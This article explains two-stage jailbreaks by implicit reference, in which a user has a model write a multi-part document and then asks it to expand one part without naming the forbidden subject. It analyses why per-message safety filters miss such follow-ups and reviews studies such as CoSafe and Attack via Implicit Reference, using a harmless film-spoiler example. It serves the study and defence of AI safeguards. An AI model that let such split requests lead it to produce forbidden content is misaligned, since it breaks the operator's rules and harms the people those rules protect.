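# Two-stage jailbreaks by implicit reference, and why message-by-message safety filters miss them

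## What the model reads and what the safety filter reads

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get an AI model to produce what its safety rules forbid. In a two-stage jailbreak, the user first obtains a longer document and then asks the model to rewrite one part without naming that part's subject. Whether a safeguard catches the second request depends largely on how much of the conversation it reads, and chat systems do not give every component the same text.

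### The conversation as the model receives it

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A chat model does the same, and Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes how a conversation becomes such a sequence. The application keeps a list of messages, each with a role and content. The common roles are "user" for what the person types, "assistant" for what the model wrote, and "system" for the operator's instructions, which usually come first. A template joins the messages into a single sequence and adds control tokens that mark where each one begins and ends. For many models, a final marker opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

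The model retains nothing of the dialogue between turns. According to Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API*, the Claude API is stateless, so the application sends the full history with every request. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests as stateless too. Both companies also offer to store the history on their own servers. Anthropic's version, still in beta, lets later requests carry only the new messages and expires five minutes after the last one. With OpenAI's, a developer can pass the identifier of an earlier response. The earlier turns still go into the model in both cases. OpenAI, for instance, bills all previous input tokens in such a chain as input again at each turn.

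Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, a paper on detecting jailbreaks early, put this into notation. Let uₜ be the user's message at turn t and yₜ the model's answer to it. Immediately before the model writes yₜ, it has the conversation prefix

oₜ = (u₁, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, uₜ).

At the second turn, the prefix holds the first request, the first answer and the new message. The model's earlier answer is therefore part of its input, just like the text the user typed.

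In very long chats, the model may work from an incomplete record because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together. Google's *Manage application history* warns developers that they cannot send the entire history with every request and need to select what is relevant. Two rounds of conversation rarely come near that limit. OpenAI's guide lists a context window of 128,000 tokens for a GPT-4o model of August 2024, enough for a book-length text.

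### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Suppose a cinema runs a chat assistant and forbids it to reveal how films end. The cinema can rely on the model to decline, add checks around the model, or do both.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The trained behavior takes effect while the model writes, based on the whole prefix oₜ. The verdict is the reply, which may be an answer, a refusal, or a mixture that declines one part of the request and supplies another. Some interfaces also return a machine-readable sign. Anthropic, for example, returns a stop reason of "refusal" and the category of policy that triggered it.

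How well a model resists jailbreaks on its own varies with the model and the attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared a Claude system with and without added classifiers on jailbreak attempts held out from training. The system refused over 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The 14% figure does not estimate how often a current model refuses a plain harmful request, because the attempts were designed to get past the model, the test was about chemical weapons, and the models tested are now several generations old. But the comparison explains why operators add outside checks.

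An input filter checks the user's message before the model runs and either lets it through or blocks it. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025), a taxonomy of defences, describes these filters as the first line of defence, partly because operators can update them without changing the model. They also save computation. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a guide to the safety filter on Amazon's Bedrock platform, shows the record of a blocked request, in which the user receives a message prewritten by the developer and the model's token count is zero.

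An output filter checks what the model writes, either when the answer is complete or while it is still streaming. Sharma and colleagues built a streaming filter that estimates at each token whether the full answer will turn out harmful, and stops the stream if the estimate passes a threshold. During their tests, an implementation error delayed the stop, letting participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text. AWS lets developers choose whether the filter finishes its assessment before any text goes out or runs in the background while the text streams.

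The terms "input filter" and "output filter" describe where a filter sits, not how it works. Two filtering methods are important here. The first, a keyword filter, blocks text containing listed words or patterns. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, describes such rules as low-cost and easy to inspect, but finds that they fail on anything that departs from the listed patterns. The cinema could block every message with the word "ending" and still let through a question about who survives.

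A guard model is a separate model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), it judges whether the user's prompt is unsafe and whether the response is unsafe given the prompt. The guard model in *ProGuard* (2025) also names a category of harm when it finds either text unsafe, and *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that WildGuard also determines whether the chat model refused. Other services return a score, as AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes, and the developer sets the threshold and chooses whether a high score leads to a block, a retry or something else.

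Guard models have partly replaced older moderation classifiers such as Google's Perspective API. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that those classifiers had a fixed set of labels and were not designed for the long, complex contexts of chat. A guard model based on a language model can handle such contexts better if it receives them as input.

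### Attack success rate and false positives

The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which a human or automated judge finds that the attack obtained harmful output. *SoK* counts a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both the guardrail and the target model, so a low rate may be due more to the model's refusal training than to the guardrail.

A rate under attack means little without the rate for plain requests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured both. They chose 264 seed prompts from eleven categories of hazard, gave them to eight open-weight models as they stood, and then applied known jailbreak techniques to the same prompts. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The difference of 7.57 percentage points is what they call the resilience gap:

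resilience gap = (share of non-violating answers at baseline) − (share of non-violating answers under attack).

Models varied widely around this average. The three smaller models, of 31 billion parameters or fewer, had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than before it. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible causes for this decrease, including real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts, and errors by the automated judges, which tended to label safe answers unsafe. Every attack in the benchmark consists of one message, so a model's grade does not directly measure how it handles a request spread over two rounds.

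Success rates from different papers are comparable only if the requests, the number of attempts and the judge are alike. *SoK* uses GPT-4o as a judge on a scale from 1 to 5 and counts only a 5 as a success, whereas Maple and colleagues count answers that violate MLCommons's assessment standard. The number of attempts also matters. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two families of attack with adjustable settings on three target models, and found that the coverage of all the tested settings together exceeded the success rate of the best single setting by 18 to 33 percentage points. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that some test sets contain "harmful" prompts that no reasonable policy would forbid, so a model that answers them has not failed.

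A false positive is a legitimate message or conversation that a safeguard blocks or flags. The cinema's keyword filter produces one when it stops a customer who asks whether the late showing is ending before the last train. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags, and it depends heavily on which inputs the testers choose. The worst guardrail in *SoK* wrongly flagged 8.3% of 805 ordinary instructions. The highest rate rose to 22.1%, from a different guardrail, on 1,000 harmless prompts selected because they look toxic. Sharma and colleagues report that their classifiers raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, though some of the added refusals may have been justified.

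### Three scopes of reading

A safeguard's scope is the text on which it bases each verdict. Let f be a check that returns safe or unsafe. A per-message filter computes f(uₜ) for the user's newest message or f(yₜ) for the model's answer. An exchange classifier computes f(uₜ, yₜ), which covers the message and the answer together. A conversation-level detector computes f(oₜ), which covers the dialogue up to and including the newest message, and it can add yₜ if it waits for the answer.

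The literature does not consistently classify guard models by how much of a conversation they read. *SoK* distinguishes token-level, sequence-level and session-level guardrails, and its tests count the output versions of WildGuard and GuardReasoner as session-level because they use both input and output. Yan and colleagues place the same two guard models among checks that "evaluate each turn independently". The disagreement shrinks if a single exchange is treated as a separate level, because a guard model can read a request and its answer together without access to the previous turn.

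Developers can often configure how much of a conversation a safety filter reads. The Bedrock filter assesses all user and assistant messages by default. If the developer marks one passage for assessment, the filter skips the unmarked text, except for a word filter that AWS's guide says still applies there. AWS presents this as a way to check only the most recent message. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a language-model guard that reads up to ten turns of history by default, which a developer can reduce to one.

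Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a switch that sends only the latest user message to the filter. The switch is off by default, but the toolkit's *BedrockGuardrailConfig* reference page lists better performance and lower cost in long conversations as its benefits. This narrow setting can also reduce false positives, because a filter that reads the whole history can block every message after the first blocked one, however innocent. Strands Agents' *Guardrails* explains that the toolkit deals with this problem by overwriting the flagged message in the stored conversation so that follow-up questions can pass.

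Sometimes nobody seems to have considered how much of the conversation the filter should read. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report by abhisekmazumdar for an open-source project, describes two checks that receive the full chat history but inspect only the last entry. An operator who knew that the checks received the history could easily have assumed that they used it.

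The table shows which of the three scopes each safeguard can read if the builder supplies the text. In a given product, a safeguard may read less than this.

| Safeguard | When it acts | One message | One exchange | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | While the model writes | Included | Included | Yes, as far as the application sends it |
| Keyword filter | Before or after the model | Yes | Each text separately | Each text separately |
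| Input filter | Before the model | Yes | No, the new answer does not exist yet | If the builder passes the history |
| Output filter | During or after the answer | Yes | If the builder passes the request too | If the builder passes the history |
| Guard model | Before, during or after the answer | Yes | Yes, as an exchange classifier | Yes, as a conversation-level detector |

A keyword filter can run over every message in a chat, but it checks each one for patterns separately, without working out how the messages relate. Output filters that read only the answer have a related weakness, because some answers can't be understood without the input. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their input classifier to block requests for such answers.

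The model and the filter can read different amounts of text. A filter that reads only the newest message may classify a follow-up as harmless, while the model also receives the earlier answer and can use it to infer what the user wants.

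## How a follow-up takes its meaning from earlier text

People rarely repeat in full what a listener already knows. Once someone has mentioned a film, people can refer to it as "it", and once someone has read out a list, they can say "the second one". Such an expression is an implicit reference because its meaning depends on earlier text, which is called its antecedent. Linguists described both long before chat models existed, and their account explains how a user can ask for something without naming it.

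### Pronouns, omissions and pointing at text

Linguists usually call a reference back to something already introduced anaphora. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaphora* first defines it roughly, as one expression depending on another for its interpretation. By the entry's own account, this definition is too broad. In "the bank of the river", the last words settle what "bank" means, but this isn't considered anaphora. The entry therefore uses examples. In "John left. He said he was ill", the pronoun takes its referent from "John". In "Mary Anne took out the garbage. Claudia did too", the second sentence omits what Claudia did, and the reader supplies it from the first. This kind of omission is called ellipsis. A pronoun can also stand for a whole claim. If a jury hears an allegation and does not believe this, "this" refers to what was alleged.

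*Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook chapter on language processing, describes how readers keep track of these links. A reader builds a discourse model, a mental record of the people and things in the text, their properties and their relations. The first mention of a thing adds an entry to the record, and later mentions refer back to that entry. In one example, a dialogue system offers a customer two flights, and the customer replies, "I'll take the second one". The reply contains neither an airline nor a time, so the system needs its own previous message to know which flight to book.

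The more prominent a thing is in a conversation, the fewer words a speaker needs to refer to it. According to Jurafsky and Martin, pronouns usually point back no further than a sentence or two, while definite phrases such as "the car" can often point back further. Mentions also tend to become shorter and less informative as people keep discussing the same thing. Ordinary users therefore often write short, vague second messages, and vagueness alone is not a sign of bad intent.

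Unlike most uses of "it", "the third section" refers to a stretch of text rather than to a person or thing that the text describes. Linguists call this discourse deixis. *Discourse Deixis* (1988) argued that readers treat segments of a text as things distinct from whatever the segments describe. Researchers disagree about how to classify discourse deixis. Jurafsky and Martin class it as an especially complex kind of coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, whereas *Reflexivity and temporality in discourse deixis* separates it from anaphora because it uses language to refer to language. The dispute makes little difference to a safeguard, since neither kind of expression can be understood without the earlier text, and "implicit reference" covers both.

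Webber's *Structure and Ostension in the Interpretation of Discourse Deixis* separates what a speaker points to from what the speaker refers to by pointing, a distinction that helps with requests to rewrite. Suppose someone announces that management has promoted Fred. A colleague may answer "That's a lie", "That's false" or "When did that happen?" Each answer points to the same announcement, but the first is about the act of making it, the second about the claim, and the third about the promotion. A speaker can also refer to the words themselves, which the linguist John Lyons called pure textual deixis. For example, someone who mishears a lock's combination and asks the speaker to repeat "that" wants the same words again.

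In a request to expand "the third section", the phrase refers to a piece of text, as in Lyons's case. But expanding that text means writing more about its subject, so the request also covers the subject even though the user never mentions it.

Webber also argues that a bare "this" or "that" can refer only to a stretch of text that forms a unit and is in focus at that point in the discourse. In one of her examples, John builds a robot for a joint project, the text adds that he learned robotics in a course, and Mary then teaches the robot to play the saxophone. A following "that" can refer to Mary's teaching or to the whole project, but not to the last two sentences alone. A phrase with a number in it, such as "the third section", is less restricted because it gives a position, so it can refer to part of a long document that neither side has mentioned since.

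Instructions often leave out the reference altogether. In Webber's example from a refrigerator repair manual, the steps for testing the door seal with a strip of paper are followed by an instruction to repeat around all four sides. The verb "repeat" has no object, so the mechanic infers the procedure from the previous sentences. A user who types only "longer, please" relies on the same kind of inference, and the message doesn't contain even a pronoun for a filter to look for.

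### The film-club example

Suppose the cinema's assistant also serves a film club. It may discuss any film but may not reveal an ending. A member asks for a three-part essay on *The Night Ferry*, an invented mystery about a murder at sea. The assistant writes one part about the ship, one about the detective and one about guilt. In the third part, it mentions that the final scene changes how the audience sees one of the passengers, but it does not identify the passenger. The member then writes, "Please make the third part longer."

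In the notation above, the first request is u₁, the essay is y₁, the follow-up is u₂, and the model's second answer is y₂. The table compares how each text reads by itself and in the conversation.

| Text | Read alone | Read in context |
|---|---|---|
| First request, u₁ | A request for an essay on a film, which the club allows | The same, since nothing comes before it |
| First answer, y₁ | An essay with a passing remark about the final scene | The antecedent for any later mention of "the third part" |
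| Follow-up, u₂ | A request for more of some third part, in some document, on some subject | A request for more about guilt in *The Night Ferry*, including its final scene |
| Second answer, y₂ | A passage about guilt that may identify the murderer | The longer third part that the member requested |

In the follow-up, "the third part" presupposes a document with at least three parts, and the essay is the only document in the conversation. The essay's third part discusses guilt in the film, with the final scene as the main evidence. Making it "longer" means adding material on that subject, and the most obvious thing missing is the passenger's name.

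The result changes if the earlier answer changes. Imagine a second conversation in which the assistant responds to the same u₁ with a different essay, y₁′, whose third part is about the music. The member sends exactly the same follow-up. Writing m(u₂ | u₁, y₁) for the meaning of the follow-up given the earlier text, we have

m(u₂ | u₁, y₁) ≠ m(u₂ | u₁, y₁′),

although u₂ is identical, letter for letter, on both sides. In one conversation the member is asking for more about the final scene, and in the other for more about the score. A per-message filter receives the same input both times.

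Even in context, the follow-up differs from "Who is the murderer?" because the assistant can do what it literally requests without revealing the murderer. For example, the assistant could lengthen the third part by discussing how earlier scenes prepare the theme of guilt. Revealing the murderer is another way to satisfy the request, perhaps the easiest. The member may also simply have liked the passage and not care about the ending. So the context shows that a spoiler is likely, but whether the assistant breaks the club's rule depends on what it writes in y₂.

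### From a hidden subject to the model's own text

*CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, June 2024) is a safety test built around this feature of language. Each of its 1,400 dialogues ends with a harmful question that refers back to its subject instead of naming it. In a film-club version, the member would chat about *The Night Ferry* for two turns and then ask, "Who is the murderer in it?" The title is missing from the last message, but the request for the murderer is explicit.

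Yu and colleagues built the dataset from BeaverTails, a collection of more than 330,000 prompts for evaluating and improving the safety of language models. They selected 100 prompts from each of its 14 categories of harm and used GPT-4 to expand each one into a dialogue that ended with the reworded question. When a prompt triggered GPT-4's own safety mechanisms, they revised it by hand. Each entry has three turns, with about ten sentences on average, and generating the set cost about $400. Two older dialogue datasets, SaFeRDialogues and HH-RLHF, typically put the harmful question at the beginning, where Yu and colleagues consider it easier for a model to detect.

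The automatic expansion did not always preserve the question. Yu and colleagues inspected 50 entries and found 3 in which the final question differed in meaning from the original or was less aggressive. At the same rate, about 84 entries in the whole dataset would be faulty, though a sample of 50 is too small for a precise estimate. If a question has lost its harmful meaning, a harmless answer to it is not evidence that the model is safe.

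In *You Know What I'm Saying* (October 2024), Wu, Mei and colleagues moved the antecedent into text that the model had just written. Their method, Attack via Implicit Reference, starts from the observation that a harmful request often combines a subject with an act. A model that refuses to help with the act will usually still discuss the subject, as the film-club assistant will discuss a film whose ending it must not reveal.

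The method has two rounds. In the first, the model writes a document about the subject, with parts that depend on one another for their meaning. In the second, the user asks for a fuller version of one part. This request contains no harmful wording because it identifies the part by its place in the document, and the model gets the rest of the meaning from the earlier text.

The last message in a CoSafe dialogue doesn't name the subject but still states the act, as in the question about the murderer. A filter that reads only this message therefore has some evidence of harm, though not always enough. Wu and colleagues' follow-up contains neither the subject nor the act, and it refers to a passage in the assistant's answer. A filter that reads all of the user's messages but none of the assistant's will still not see that passage.

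They also differ in who writes the context. GPT-4 wrote the CoSafe dialogues in advance, so every tested model could receive the same ones. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, each model produced its own first answer, and the follow-up built on that answer. This is closer to a real chat, but the results are harder to interpret. A failed attempt may mean that the model recognised the follow-up as harmful, or only that its first answer gave the follow-up little to build on.

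Yu and colleagues say they are, to their knowledge, the first to study the safety of models under coreference in dialogue. Wu and colleagues say the vulnerability they describe was previously overlooked, although they cite five earlier works that built up harmful context over several rounds. Their contribution is to combine a divided request with a reference to the model's own text. They tested this only on writing tasks, but expect it to carry over to other material in which one part depends on another.

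### A formula for dependence on earlier tasks

Wu and colleagues express the idea in a formula. They treat a conversation as a series of tasks, which they call objectives, and write

P_M(R) = P_M(Oₙ + Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ⁻¹ α(Oₙ, Oᵢ) · Oᵢ).

M is the model and R is the result, the text it generates. O₁ to Oₙ are the tasks in order, so Oₙ is the latest. P_M(R) is the probability that the model produces R. α(Oₙ, Oᵢ) is the "attention weight" between the latest task and an earlier one. Attention is the mechanism that makes some earlier tokens influence a language model's next token more than others.

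With only two tasks, the formula shrinks to

P_M(R) = P_M(O₂ + α(O₂, O₁) · O₁).

In the film-club case, O₁ would be the task of writing about guilt in *The Night Ferry*, and O₂ the task of making the third part longer. If α is zero, only O₂ remains, and the model has to lengthen the third part without knowing what it is part of. As α grows, the earlier task has more influence on the answer. The formula thus fairly describes implicit reference, where the latest request takes its content from an earlier one.

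The formula is mathematically incomplete. Its left side gives the probability of a particular result R, but its right side applies P_M to a sum of tasks and does not include R. A probability needs an event, such as "the model writes R", and a sum of tasks is not an event. The sum is also undefined, because each task is an instruction in words, and Wu and colleagues do not explain what it means to multiply an instruction by a number and add it to another. One could represent each task as a list of numbers, but the formula would then need a rule for making that list and another for turning the total into a probability.

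The weight α has a similar problem. A transformer, the usual type of language model, computes attention between individual tokens, many times over in different parts of the network. The formula has a single weight for each pair of tasks, each of which may be dozens of tokens long, and it gives no rule for combining the many attention values into that weight. It also adds up the tasks, whereas a follow-up refers to the text the model wrote in response to a task. In the film club example, the same O₁ could have led to an essay with a different third part, which would have changed what the follow-up meant.

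The paper's main experiments don't test the formula either. They count successful attacks across different models, model sizes, and numbers of tasks, but none of them estimates α or uses the formula to predict a success rate. The results could agree with the general idea that models draw on earlier text, but they cannot confirm that the tasks combine as the formula describes.

Standard notation can express the dependence without these gaps. Before the second answer, the model has the prefix o₂ = (u₁, y₁, u₂). If the answer R consists of the tokens r₁ to r_k, its probability is

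P_M(R | o₂) = P_M(r₁ | o₂) · P_M(r₂ | o₂, r₁) · … · P_M(r_k | o₂, r₁, …, r_k₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the conversation and the answer so far. The earlier essay y₁ is part of o₂, so it can affect every factor. But the equation holds for any reply by such a model, harmless or harmful, so it does not explain why a safeguard fails.

It does suggest a measurement. Take a fixed passage R that reveals the murderer, and compare its probability after the original essay with its probability after the essay whose third part is about music:

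D = log P_M(R | u₁, y₁, u₂) − log P_M(R | u₁, y₁′, u₂).

A clearly positive D would mean that the model is more likely to write the spoiler when the third part is about the ending. It would measure how much the answer depends on the antecedent, for one passage and one pair of essays. It would not identify which attention weights produced the difference. The answer could also depend strongly on the antecedent even if the model gives the spoiler a very low probability.

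### Where the pattern breaks

The pattern fails most simply when the model refuses in the first round. In a close parallel from linguistics, Jurafsky and Martin point out that after "Janet doesn't have a car", nobody can sensibly continue with "It is a Toyota", because the first sentence introduces no car for "it" to refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example with a bottle of wine that Bryan didn't buy. If the film-club assistant declines to write the essay, "the third part" likewise has nothing to refer to. If it writes two parts and declines the third, the phrase may have only the refusal to refer to.

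However, readers can sometimes make sense of a reference that has no antecedent. In one of Webber's examples, a narrator walks up to a house and notices that "the side door" is open. The text has not mentioned a side door, and not every house has one, but readers assume that this house does. This is called accommodation. A model might likewise invent a third part instead of asking which one the user means. If the model refuses in the first round, the text that the pattern relies on is missing, but the model still has to handle the next message sensibly.

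Refusals can also come before the conversation with the target model starts. Wu and colleagues used a language model to prepare the first request from a harmful one. They report that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, had trouble understanding this task, while two newer models often declined it. These failures depend on the model preparing the request, so they are weak evidence of how well the target model would resist.

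The attack can also fail because the model misreads the reference. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest model they tested, Qwen-2-0.5B, gave fewer harmful answers than larger models in its family in several categories. They attribute this to answers that often failed to meet the judge's standard for harm, not to an ability to detect the intent. A low attack success rate against a weak model can therefore reflect poor comprehension, and the protection may disappear in a more capable version.

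Strong models now seem to make few such mistakes, at least when the reference gives a position. A related test, multi-round coreference resolution, requires the model to retrieve one particular instance of a request from a long conversation containing several similar ones, according to the database company Chroma. According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025), the test first appeared in Google's report on Gemini 1.5 and in a 2024 paper called *Michelangelo*, and OpenAI later released an open version. In September 2026, the blogger Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's "eight-needle" benchmark, apparently a version of this test, with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. With inputs up to twice as long, it scored 96.3%. Finding the third part of a short essay from the previous turn should be much easier.

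Finding the right passage does not settle every ambiguity. Webber compares two sentences about a man trying to keep his marriage from falling apart. "That" means keeping the marriage together in "when that became impossible", but it means the marriage falling apart in "when that became inevitable". Only the last word shows which part of the earlier text the writer means. Similarly, a follow-up that mentions "the third part" might or might not count an introduction as the first, and one that asks for "more detail" might concern the theme or the plot.

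The pattern needs a subject that the model is willing to discuss, separate from the act it would refuse, and some requests can't be split this way. If the club barred all discussion of *The Night Ferry*, not just its ending, a request for an essay on the film would already break the rule. Wu and colleagues give this limit as the likely reason their attack did less well on sexual content with most models, and on physical harm with several.

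They did not test that explanation separately, and it may not be the only one. Yu and colleagues also saw fewer harmful answers in their sexually explicit category when the question came at the end of a dialogue than when it stood alone. Those questions still expressed the act, so a failure to separate the act from the subject cannot explain the drop. To settle this, a study would have to compare separable and inseparable requests within the same category, with the severity of the harm held constant.

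Finally, the earlier text can help the model recognize a request it should refuse. Yu and colleagues found that two of their five models, LLaMA3 and Mistral, gave harmful answers less often to the dialogues than to the original single prompts. One of several reasons they suggest is that a dialogue contains more information than a single prompt, which helps the model avoid an unsafe answer. The film-club assistant likewise has to read the essay to find out what "the third part" means, and from the same essay it can tell that a longer version would come close to the ending.

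## Why a filter that reads one message misses the follow-up

When the film-club member asks the assistant to make the third part longer, a per-message input filter receives only that sentence, without the essay, the film title or the first request. It therefore classifies the sentence the same way in every conversation, including those where people are editing cover letters or wedding speeches.

### Identical words, identical verdict

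Let f be the filter and u the exact text of the follow-up. Collect every conversation on a service in which the newest message is u, and let p be the share of them in which the answer would be text that the rules forbid. The filter computes f(u), which has a single value. If that value is "safe", the filter is wrong about all the harmful conversations, a share of p. If it is "unsafe", the filter is wrong about all the others, a share of 1 − p. Its error on these conversations therefore cannot fall below the smaller of the two:

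error on u ≥ min(p, 1 − p).

A filter that decides partly at random does no better. Suppose it blocks u with probability q. Its expected error is then

(1 − q) · p + q · (1 − p),

which lies between p and 1 − p for any q. Such a filter also blocks the same fraction q of harmful and legitimate conversations, so on this message it performs like a coin toss.

Suppose a writing service receives 100,000 identical requests to lengthen a section, and 20 of them come from conversations in which the longer section would be harmful, so p is 0.0002. The filter can allow the message and miss all 20, or block it and also stop 99,980 legitimate requests. Blocking 1% of requests at random would stop about 1,000 legitimate requests and an average of 0.2 attacks. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a safeguard when attacks are rare, because a filter that allows everything is right 99.98% of the time.

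Blocking the message is the better choice if a missed attack does more than 4,999 times as much harm as a blocked legitimate request, because 99,980 divided by 20 is 4,999. Nobody would accept that trade to prevent a film spoiler. An operator worried about weapons capable of mass killing might, but blocking the message would take an ordinary editing function away from everybody.

Real users phrase the same request in many ways, and the wording itself may carry some information. Write P(u) for how often a wording occurs and p(u) for the harmful share among conversations that contain it. The lowest error any per-message filter can reach over all messages is

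Σᵤ P(u) · min(p(u), 1 − p(u)).

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. It is small when the wording separates attacks from ordinary use. If one automated tool always produced the same peculiar sentence, p(u) for that sentence would be close to 1, and a filter could learn to block it as a spam filter learns a template. That filter would recognise the tool, but it still couldn't tell an attack from ordinary use when both are plain editing requests.

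Improving the filter with a larger model, more training data or a longer list of categories does not change the bound, because the missing information is not in the one message the filter reads. The bound changes only if the filter also reads other messages in the conversation.

### What signal each kind of check needs

Developers built most input checks to catch attacks that leave some kind of trace in the message, and an ordinary editing request has no such trace.

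The cinema's keyword filter might list "ending", "killer" and "murderer", but the member's follow-up contains none of these words. Adding "third part" or "longer" to the list would block harmless uses along with harmful ones, as in the arithmetic above. Checking the whole conversation history against the list does not help much either, because the club allows discussion of the film, so its filter must already let through the words that discussion uses.

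A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a message of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, and at one in ten thousand it would be 10,000. The perplexity check works against attacks that attach a string of characters found by automated search, because such strings usually look like gibberish. Wu and colleagues describe a version that also uses message length and a classifier built from decision trees to reduce false positives. The follow-up is plain English, so it scores low. Including the earlier conversation would lower its score further, because a request for more of the third part is less surprising after a three-part essay than on its own.

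SmoothLLM, the best-known defense based on random perturbation, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each and compares the model's responses. A string found by automated search often stops working when a few of its characters change, but a normal sentence still works. "Plaese make the thirf part longer" is still clear. Changes heavy enough to hide which part the member meant would spoil an innocent request just as thoroughly. SmoothLLM has one advantage over a pure input filter because the target model answers the altered copies. If the application supplies the history, the model may refuse because of what the history contains, but that protection comes from refusal training, not from the perturbation.

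Erase-and-Check is meant to catch harmful requests buried in other text. It removes tokens from a message step by step and passes each shortened version to a safety filter. The message fails if the filter judges any version unsafe. If a member surrounded "Who is the murderer?" with a paragraph of padding, some of the deletions would strip the padding and expose the question. Deleting words from the follow-up leaves phrases like "make the part longer" or "the third part", but it can't reveal a mention of the murderer because the follow-up never contained one.

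The repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If g wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, a message with 20 shortened versions would have a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The true figure would be lower because errors on near-identical texts are not independent.

Guard models are more flexible than any of these. They can recognise a question about the murderer even when its wording is on no list. But they need evidence of harm in the text they receive, or a resemblance to attacks they met in training. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small models that detect jailbreaks and injected instructions, relies on resemblance and was trained on a large collection of known vulnerabilities. A polite editing request looks like any other, so it gives little sign of either harm or a known attack.

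More training on such requests would not fix this. Suppose a developer trained a per-message guard model on the 100,000 identical messages, 20 of them labelled harmful. The usual training objective penalises a score s by −log s when the label is "harmful" and by −log(1 − s) otherwise, so the average penalty is lowest when s equals p, the fraction labelled harmful. A perfectly trained model would therefore give every copy a score of 0.0002. Lowering the threshold past that value would switch the filter from allowing every copy to blocking every copy.

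How much this matters in practice depends on how often attacks look like the follow-up. Yan and colleagues tested five guard models, each judging one turn at a time, on three collections of multi-turn jailbreaks. They matched the attacks with harmless conversations on the same topics, so a guard could not succeed by recognising the topic. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The guards' AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, and their false positive rates from 11.5% to 23.8%.

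They also measured the detection lead, c − t, where c is the turn at which the target model first gives a harmful answer and t is the turn at which the guard first raises an alarm. The lead was negative for every guard on every collection, from −0.07 to −0.89 turns, so on average the alarm came after the harmful answer.

These attacks mostly escalate over the conversation, and many of their messages contain some evidence of harm, which is why the guards did better than chance. A follow-up that only asks for an edit contains less evidence. Yan and colleagues were comparing the guards with their own detector, so an independent replication would be useful. Their result still fits the view of Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, that defences which judge each message in isolation transfer poorly to attacks over several turns.

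### The defence test of 2024

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested their own attack against three of these checks: SmoothLLM, a perplexity filter and Erase-and-Check. They took all three from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They left out methods that retrain the model because fine-tuning can lower its performance and make it refuse harmless requests.

For each of the benchmark's 100 harmful requests, the researchers took their last attempt against GPT-4o and extracted the first-round prompt and the second-round conversation history. They ran this material with each defence and with no defence, and counted the answers that contained typical refusal wording.

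| Defence | Refusals in the first round | Refusals in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| SmoothLLM | 9% | 9% |
| Perplexity filter | 8% | 8% |
| Erase-and-Check | 4% | 30% |

Each cell has only about 100 requests, so small differences mean little. Ten refusals in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 17%, so these results do not distinguish SmoothLLM or the perplexity filter from no defence, as one would expect from the signals they rely on. The rise to 30% with Erase-and-Check is unlikely to be due to chance, since 30 refusals in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 22% to 40%. Wu and colleagues still consider it insufficient, because 70% of the second-round requests were not refused.

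The second-round test ran Erase-and-Check on the conversation history, including the first request and the first answer, as well as the follow-up. The table therefore does not measure per-message filtering, and the added history may be the reason for the improvement. Erase-and-Check deletes words and looks for something unsafe in the remainder, so it has far more to find in an essay about a dangerous subject than in a sentence asking for a longer section. It also has more text in which to raise a false alarm. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not run Erase-and-Check on the follow-up alone.

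The first-round figure for Erase-and-Check is odd. The refusal rate fell from 10% to 4%, although a filter that only adds blocks should not reduce refusals. A gap of this size could be due to chance, or some blocked requests may have received a reply without the expected refusal wording. Wu and colleagues attribute the slight changes with the other two defences to alterations in the prompt, but do not explain this one.

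Counting refusals by keywords also makes the percentages less certain, because it misses refusals in unusual words and counts answers that apologise and then comply as refusals. Even an answer that doesn't refuse may be harmless, since it may be vague or off the subject. Subtracting a refusal percentage from 100 therefore does not give an attack success rate.

Wu and colleagues stopped attacking a request once an attempt had succeeded, so the last attempt was usually one that had already worked against GPT-4o. The way the sample was selected therefore partly explains the low refusal rate without a defence.

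Finally, they did not test a trained guard model on its own. Erase-and-Check contains a safety filter, but its score reflects the deletion procedure as well as the filter. They also ran no legitimate conversations through the defences, so their results don't show how many legitimate requests a defence with a 30% refusal rate would also refuse. If it refused 30% of all editing requests, it would be useless.

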